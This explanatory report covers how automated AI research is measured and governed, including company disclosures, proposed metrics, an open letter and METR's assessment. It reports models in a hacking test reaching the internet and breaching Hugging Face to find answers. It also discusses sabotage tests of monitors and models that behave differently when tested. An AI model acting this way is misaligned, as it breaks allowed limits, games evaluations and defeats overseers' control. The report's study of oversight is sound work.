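# Governance and transparency proposals for automated AI research

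## Automated AI research and the information governments lack

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do work that human researchers and engineers would otherwise do. It ranges from a programmer accepting a few suggested lines of code to a process, so far hypothetical, that runs without people. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would bring on an "intelligence explosion". Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now use those models to build the next ones. They do this on their own computers, with their own code, mostly out of public view.

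Several AI companies expect that AI could soon do most of their research, and some of their leaders worry about the result. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that governments and other outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure to learn how far this change has gone. Researchers, legislators and the companies themselves have proposed ways to measure automated AI research, report it, slow it down or verify limits on it.

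### How developers build a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a better way to filter training data or a change to the training procedure. Engineers turn these ideas into code and try them in small experiments, where many fail. The ideas that work go into a large training run, which uses a great deal of expensive computing power. The model then goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Developers then run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, and use the results to develop the next round of ideas.

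Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides AI development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). Toner and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. In their account, research engineers implement experiments, fix bugs and collect datasets, while research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which projects get computing power.

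AI took over engineering tasks first. At a July 2025 CSET workshop, a machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company had used internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Developers also use language models at very large scale to filter training data and grade answers.

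AI models have since taken on parts of the research itself. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduced the public comments that AI company employees had attached to an open letter. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude, wrote that models do more of his team's work every month, including infrastructure, code optimization, and the design and analysis of experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code, but that he now gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. Both men were writing in support of the letter and neither gave a figure, but they have direct knowledge of the work they describe.

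People still set the direction of AI research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Deciding which research programme should get the next big training run is a different kind of task, and Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for it.

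### Share, speed and oversight

Public discussion of automated research tends to conflate the share of the work that AI does, the acceleration of AI progress, and the loss of human oversight. Companies add to the confusion by using "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some apply it to any use of AI to help build better AI, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous loop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

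AI can do a rising share of research work without speeding up research much. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the steps that remain slow limit how much faster the whole process can become. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole process then runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does 80% of the work at ten times human speed, the total speed-up is about 3.6 times. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the total speed-up could not exceed 5 times.

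As Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The study tested tools from early 2025 and is poor evidence about current ones, but it does show that heavy use of AI tools doesn't always make programmers faster.

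AI progress can also accelerate without automation. A developer that doubles its computing budget, or whose staff find a better training method, may improve its models faster while AI's share of the work stays the same. Faster capability gains alone are therefore weak evidence that AI is doing the research.

Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to decline as automation grows, because AI-run research would produce less that humans can read and leave them less time to read it. But the decline is partly a choice. As long as Anthropic's engineers review what Claude writes, Claude can write a high share of the code under real oversight, though the review slows the work. If Anthropic dropped the review, the work would go faster and people would understand less of it, but AI's share of the coding would stay the same. A government that receives only the percentage of code written by AI could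 not tell the two situations apart.

### Why rules tied to release do not reach the activity

Regulation that takes effect when a product reaches customers, though the simplest kind, comes too late for automated research. Before releasing a new model, developers often use it in their own research, where it can help design its successor. That research yields better training methods, experiment logs and model weights, all of which stay inside the company, so it leaves no product for outsiders to inspect. An inspector can test the finished model to measure its abilities, but cannot tell from it how much of the research AI did, how quickly, or whether anyone was checking.

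In 2025, most of the researchers a journalist interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* estimated that companies' internal models were about one release ahead of their public ones, reasoning that market pressure keeps companies from holding back their best work. Toner and colleagues suggest that the gap might widen if research automation becomes a competitive advantage, because a developer may then prefer to keep its best model to itself for longer. Both views rest on the assumption that the internal model will become a product, which isn't true of every internal model.

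The clearest case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in a closed environment with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) first attributed the break-in to its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, OpenAI said this prototype had primarily driven the incident. Only a small number of OpenAI staff had used it, according to the technical report that CyberScoop quotes.

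A rule that begins at release would not have covered a model like the prototype, which had no rollout. US officials were controlling releases that summer. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

Hugging Face, the victim, also announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. One OpenAI team noticed unauthorized internet access and communication between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its models on 20 July and told the public the next day. An independent account required two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates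 frontier models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to work on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The models were taking a test, and nobody had put them in charge of building a successor, so this was not runaway research. The case supports the narrower claims that an unreleased model can harm people outside the company that made it and that oversight can lapse even when AI has not taken over the research.

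### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Whether automation will speed up AI progress, and by how much, is disputed. In 2025, Transformer cited estimates from interviews with AI researchers that ranged from a doubling of the pace to a twentyfold increase. The CSET workshop, held behind closed doors over a day and a half, brought together people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society to find out where the disagreement lies. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now, but disagreed on how likely it is.

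Toner and colleagues report that participants easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. In the most dramatic one, AI first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then takes over more and more tasks and makes it 10, 100, and then 1,000 times as productive, as each gain helps to clear the next obstacle. In a second picture, automation spreads just as far, but the extra research does not improve AI enough to sustain progress, and capabilities level off early. The two pictures differ in the rate of return on research. Growth accelerates if each doubling of research output takes less time than the last, but slows if new advances become harder to find faster than the added research can offset.

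Other participants expected Amdahl's law to hold. AI would write code and run experiments, but slower human work, such as devising whole research programmes, would still limit overall progress. On the "expanding pie" view, researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so progress might be very rapid with humans still central to it.

The workshop report is pessimistic that data will settle the matter, because each camp can explain the other's best evidence in its own terms. In mid-2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as evidence that the models lacked general intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed the software tools around the model and thought performance would jump once somebody fixed them. The camps also disagree about what successes mean. As AI completes more research tasks, one camp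 sees a process that will speed up the automation of the rest, while the other sees AI using up the tasks that are unusually easy to specify and grade, which brings the next obstacle closer.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but the argument has hardly changed. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on the share of its research that Claude leads. Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that such plots show research coming ever closer to full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He said experiments in having models improve other models had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps.

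The expanding pie view would gain support if researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, and lose support if they ran out of such work. But evidence about the hardest tasks, such as setting research strategy, may appear only shortly before full automation.

People also disagree about how much automated AI research would matter outside the companies doing it. An AI system that excels at AI research might learn other fields quickly from little data, in which case governments might get almost no warning before it affected everyone else. Or it might need large amounts of new data and slow trial and error in the physical world, as human experts do. Governments would then have a delay they could use between the automation of a laboratory and its wider effects.

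### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter whose comments appear above. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They argued that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

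SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories to the open letter on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories were unusually senior, and the early list included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Of the first-day signatories, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and 267 people signed anonymously. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* repeats a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that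 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said separately that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

The letter does not define pacing, describe the tools, specify the level of automation at which anyone should use them, or identify who would decide. Several signatories acknowledged these gaps. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that the central phrase needs much more clarity. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right target. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

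Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the whole letter is too soft, objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks this was deliberate and correct, because the letter needed the ambiguity to get so many signatures. That seems right as an account of how to build a coalition, but a legislator who wanted to act on the letter would still have to write nearly all of the legislation.

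The signatories also proposed building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models, but by the time a model is released, the automated research has already happened. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in his comment that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems beyond independent scrutiny. His colleague Jason Wolfe would begin with domestic transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because he thinks the public and policymakers need that information to make democratic decisions about AI.

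## How developers measure their own automation, and the metrics researchers propose

The two companies whose staff supplied most of the signatures on the letter both published figures of the kind Wolfe asked for, OpenAI on 6 September 2026 and Anthropic on 17 September. Each company chose its own measures and collected its own data, and the two sets of figures barely overlap.

### The share of code that AI writes

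Code is the easiest thing to count because every change passes through a company's repositories. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's production code, or over 90% by the leadership's estimate. It also reports that Anthropic now produces eight times as much code per engineer, though the real gain in productivity is unclear. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an Alphabet figure of 50% of new code at Google. But Google also builds a search engine and a phone operating system, so its figure doesn't measure AI research specifically.

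AI can also write a high percentage of code without automating any existing work. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines by hand, as she always has, and then asks a model for 400 lines of tests that she would not otherwise have written. AI's share of her code is now 80%, but she has as much to do as before.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems and that AI made its research significantly faster. But the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

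### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's newer measure, the R&D Automation Index, rates tasks instead of counting lines of code. The rating scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI modelled its work on O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 jobs that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's tasks are too broad to be much use here. For example, the first one listed for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company and rated each from 0 to 5.

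| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps with the odd lookup, brainstorm or polish; the work itself stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
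| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic rated its own work on this scale by examining internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work Claude "leads", meaning level 4, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at level 3. Anthropic found no area at level 5, where Claude would handle every step without a person, from spotting a problem and deciding what to do about it to building, testing and deploying a solution.

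The jump from 1% to 26% depends heavily on where the line between levels 3 and 4 falls. Level 3 ("large chunks under close direction") and level 4 ("most of the task from a high-level request") are neighbouring points on a continuum, so a modest improvement across many tasks can move many of them to level 4 at once. Two thirds of the work is now just below level 4, so this could happen again. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

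Slack messages and documents are also an uneven record of research. They capture the jobs staff hand to Claude but miss the thinking someone does on a walk, which could inflate AI's apparent share. A newer Claude might also credit AI with more of the work than an older one did, given the same record. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An outside checker could test for a difference between Claude versions fairly cheaply by having people, or another company's model, rate a sample of the same records from both months.

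The index measures AI's share of the work, not how fast the work gets done. Ghaffary therefore overstates the result in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* by calling it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first deadline by its own measurements. Its definition of an intern doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help a person may give, so OpenAI could decide for itself when the system qualified.

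Most of the supporting figures concern use. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, total agent running time had been below total human working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. eWeek points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, if a researcher has four agents work on the same bug and keeps only the best fix, the running time of all four still counts.

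OpenAI also counted experiments per active experimenter, and in August the number was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. It rose as use of Codex, the company's coding agent, increased. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over the same period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments anyway.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by the six phases in Epoch AI's task list: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads or writes. Token counts are a poor measure of planning because an agent may need many thousands of tokens to write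 a program but only a few dozen to recommend cancelling a project.

Some everyday evidence is more convincing, because it's hard to see why anyone would have exaggerated it. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked instead. Several teams that held office hours for people struggling with experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

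OpenAI then used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This figure leaves out failed tasks, and four to eight hours is much less than the "few days" in the definition of an intern. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which would make the agents look better than they are if the messiest research tasks are also the hardest to grade.

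### From faster work to faster progress

OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures, which is what Amdahl's law predicts. If AI does 80% of a 100-hour project ten times faster, its part shrinks to 8 hours, but people still need 20 hours for the rest, so the whole project goes only about 3.6 times faster. The human part grows from a fifth of the total time to more than two thirds.

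Anthropic's 26% is a much smaller share. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else stayed the same, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. A larger gain would have to come mostly from the level 3 work, which people still direct closely. This estimate assumes that the index gives shares of the hours the work would have taken without AI. A share of the tasks Anthropic does today could be quite different, because cheap AI labour encourages people to take on tasks they would once have skipped.

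These measures concern labour, but AI research also needs computing power. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of research labour as being as useful to a company as having its employees run five times faster. It adds that research need not go five times faster, because labour is only one input. Economists often model this by raising each input to an exponent and multiplying the results. If labour and computing power each had an exponent of one half, 3.6 times as much labour on the same chips would yield about 1.9 times as much research (the square root of 3.6). Nobody knows the right exponents for AI research. If a shortage of chips for experiments strictly limits progress, the gain would be smaller still.

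Other factors also limit how much extra labour speeds up progress. The 3.6 figure is based on the assumption that people whose coding is now done by AI can do the remaining work, but a good programmer is not always good at choosing experiments. Diminishing returns, which some participants in the CSET workshop expected, would reduce the gain further.

The estimate can also err in the other direction. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A company with such a system could waste less computing power on bad ideas and so make more progress with the same amount.

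### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the AI governance research group GovAI, published their proposals in March 2026, six months before the two company disclosures. They argued that existing data gave poor coverage of the extent of automation and almost none of its consequences, and they proposed fourteen metrics to fill these gaps.

They define oversight as the extent to which people understand the AI research process and exercise informed control over it. Oversight capacity is people's ability to do this, which depends on expertise, time and tools. Oversight achieved is how much they do, which can fall short of capacity if a company finds reviews too slow or expensive. Oversight demand is how much the research needs, which rises if AI makes more errors, produces more work to check or takes part in weightier decisions. The gap between oversight demand and oversight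 achieved matters most.

| Metric | What it tracks | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Extent, progress | Anyone with access to the model |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Extent, progress, oversight demand | Whoever runs the trial |
| Tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage | Oversight capacity | The company |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Oversight demand | Anyone with access to the model |
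| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Extent, progress | The company; outsiders can estimate it |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Extent, progress, oversight capacity | The company |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Extent, oversight achieved and demand | The company |
| How researchers spend their time | Extent, oversight achieved | The company |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | Oversight achieved and demand | The company |
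| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Oversight demand | The company |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Extent, progress, oversight capacity and achieved | The company; outsiders can estimate headcount |
| Division of computing power between activities | Extent | The company; outsiders can estimate it |
| Computing's share of research spending | Extent | The company |
| What AI may do with and without human approval | Extent, oversight demand | The company |

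#### Extent of automation

Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to obtain but among the least informative about actual use. Success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun a published study from its code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Anthropic cites this result but still concludes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Most of them test software engineering, and their questions may leak into training data. A company can also leave out its weak results.

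Trials get closer to real work. Researchers give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams, with fixed rules for how the mixed teams collaborate. AI has high potential to automate those tasks if it does best alone, while people still contribute something if the mixed teams do best. But skilled engineers are expensive to recruit, and using a different group next year would make the trend hard to interpret.

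Surveys cost much less, but people are bad at answering them accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Staff may also have reason to exaggerate if their employer sells the tool. Time-tracking software wouldn't rely on memory, but the company would have to monitor its employees closely.

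A company's financial records can also provide evidence of automation. If AI replaces researchers, computing should make up a growing share of research spending. But that share would also grow if the company bought chips for one large training run, and it would shrink if competition for researchers raised salaries. Headcount is also an unreliable measure, because a fast-growing company can automate heavily and hire at the same time.

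The division of computing power is more revealing, since one would expect a shift towards running models for internal use if AI were taking over the work. OpenAI's post shows how easily a partial figure could mislead. On 7 August the company restricted work on its new Astra model because of signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. An inspector who saw only the Astra figure would have thought that research had collapsed, but the total changed so little that it would hardly have shown the restriction.

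Lists of what AI may do without approval are easy to compile, but they record only formal permissions. A researcher who approves every request without reading it gives an agent more freedom than the list shows.

#### Rate of progress

Computing efficiency is the most direct of the progress metrics. If a company needs half as much computing power this year as last year to reach the same score, its efficiency has doubled. The company knows how much computing power it used, but outsiders have to estimate it. Chan and colleagues suggest that large and sustained improvements could be a sign of automation, but better ideas from people would also raise efficiency. A company could make its figures look better by training specifically for the chosen test, or by training a small model on a large model's answers without counting the computing power used for the large one.

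Chan and colleagues also want to know whether safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research. They worry that it will lag because safety is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. They recommend comparing AI's performance on safety and capabilities tasks, and comparing the gains that safety teams and other teams report.

Anthropic has published a simpler measure, the share of computing power that goes to safety work. In the week of 13 to 20 July, that share was about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic regards both figures as conservative estimates and notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. The figures cover one input over a single week, so readers can't tell from them whether safety research is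 keeping up. They also depend on what the company counts as safety work, since some of it, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, also improves the product.

#### Oversight

To test oversight capacity, testers instruct a model to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a copy of the company's research environment, and count how often the oversight systems catch it. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this test as low to moderate, because the copy has to closely resemble the real one. The test also does not show whether models would attempt sabotage unprompted. Tests for misaligned behaviour are meant to measure this, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a good result may overstate how well they behave outside tests.

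To measure the oversight achieved, the company tags AI-produced code and analyses, records how carefully people reviewed them, and later counts the defects in the finished work. The results could wrongly suggest that careful review leads to more defects. Staff probably review the riskiest work most closely, so that work could have the most defects even if the reviews are excellent.

Anthropic reported in September that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or more than 21,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

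A low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things it should block. To find out which, Anthropic would need to plant sabotage and see whether the monitor catches it. Because of this ambiguity, Chan and colleagues want companies to use the metrics in combination. They also say that if AI takes a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase, a company should worry more than it would about either trend alone.

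### Which figures outsiders could compare

Benchmark scores are the best candidates for comparing companies, because one tester can run the same tasks with the same software on every model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to place models evaluated on different benchmarks on a single scale. The method can also detect rapid accelerations in progress and estimate gains in efficiency.

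A ranking based only on public models would make a company look slower the more models it left unreleased. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR used internal data for its November 2026 finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

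Headcount, computing's share of spending and the division of computing power could become comparable across developers if somebody wrote common accounting rules. These would have to specify whether an engineer who maintains a data centre counts as an AI researcher, and how to treat a company like Google, where research and products share staff and chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the two computing metrics confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals, which would protect trade secrets but prevent the public from comparing developers.

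The automation index is harder to compare across developers. Anthropic says other developers could publish similar measurements regularly, but acknowledges that no standard method exists. A fair comparison would need the same tasks, weights and rater, preferably a rater that none of the companies built. Anthropic and OpenAI both drew on Epoch AI's work, but Anthropic used its scale to rate work and OpenAI used its categories to count tokens, so there is no OpenAI figure comparable to Anthropic's 26%.

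Shares of AI-written code, agent-workdays and self-reported speed-ups are not comparable between companies because they depend on each company's tools and habits. Counts of subversion attempts are even less comparable, because the company with the best detection will report the most incidents and look the most dangerous. These figures can still show a trend within one company if the method stays the same. When a company replaces its monitor or rating model, it should also run the new one on the old data to show whether a change in the figures came from the research or from the new measurement method.

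## METR's assessment of Anthropic from inside the company

METR tried to measure, from inside Anthropic, whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's use of AI probably caused most of the speedup. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

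### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

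METR's team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. It also saw which employees Anthropic credited with particular advances, and internal documents about research AI had contributed on its own. The team interviewed about 15 key employees. thezvi judges that METR got most of what it asked for.

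Two Anthropic researchers met the team often, collected data and ran analyses for it. METR believes they know as much as anyone at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help must have let the team do much more in eleven weeks, but it also meant that employees of the company under assessment prepared part of the evidence.

Anthropic withheld some information from METR. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and the company refused to share data in a small number of cases. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check would have been useful because the published estimates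 of safety's share, 6% and 12%, are Anthropic's own.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic did give METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR can't do this work without the companies' permission, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

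Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was about to hold its initial public offering, and an independent finding of rapid progress could appeal to investors even while it alarmed others.

### How METR measured the change

METR compared the growth of Anthropic's capability index, AECI, before and after October 2025. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built because few individual benchmarks can measure both older and newer models. A test that was hard for a 2024 model is often trivial for a 2026 one.

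Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and its score should approach 100% as its capability rises. The method uses the values that best fit all the known scores. Models scored on two benchmarks make it possible to compare models scored on only one of them.

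METR estimates that the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic would make nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

That interval allows for noise in the data under one method of analysis. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case a comparison with their models would hide some of its real progress.

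METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Saturation makes recent growth harder to measure because, near the top of a benchmark, a small change in score implies a large change in capability. Under the formula above, a model that goes from 95% to 97% gains more than six times as much capability as one that goes from 50% to 52%. A few badly written questions could therefore shift the estimates for the newest models a lot.

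| Estimate of acceleration | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with its earlier growth |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same comparison under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 times | The same comparison with other developers' models included |
| About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement on well-specified tasks, using all the evidence it saw |

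The overall judgement is the one to quote because it is based on the internal evidence as well as the index. It is still a judgement, and the team disagreed about it. According to METR's text, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, most of the project's staff came to think a doubling was likely. They were less sure how far the result extends to broader, less clearly defined work.

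### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times its old rate, AI would supply about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore make progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, less than the headline doubling.

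Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The public part is largely an argument by elimination. METR had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely because advances get harder to find and progress depends on computing power. Some other input would have had to grow enormously to offset these limits, and AI labour is the obvious candidate.

#### Computing power and other explanations

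Anthropic uses far more computing power than it used to, but that alone can't explain why the index began rising faster. Computing power that grows by the same percentage every year should produce a steady rise, so its growth would have had to speed up too. METR saw the figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth there did not cause the acceleration.

Outsiders had been unable to settle this point. Earlier in 2026, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined why scores jumped with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One possible cause was unusually heavy use of computing power, since leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus line. If so, the jump might have been temporary. But nobody outside the company had reliable compute figures for recent models.

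METR's statement covers training, but research also uses computing power for experiments. Researchers with many more chips for experiments might find improvements faster with or without AI. This would matter less if AI agents now design and run most experiments, but the improvements would then be due to both the chips and the agents, and a figure like 80% would be hard to define.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have sped up Anthropic's progress. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The argument works well for a breakthrough, which normally improves a company's models once without changing the rate of progress afterwards. It works less well for hiring, because a company that doubles its research staff could keep improving its models faster for as long as the extra people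 stay. METR had the headcount data needed to examine this, which is a reason to give its judgement some weight, but readers can't repeat the check.

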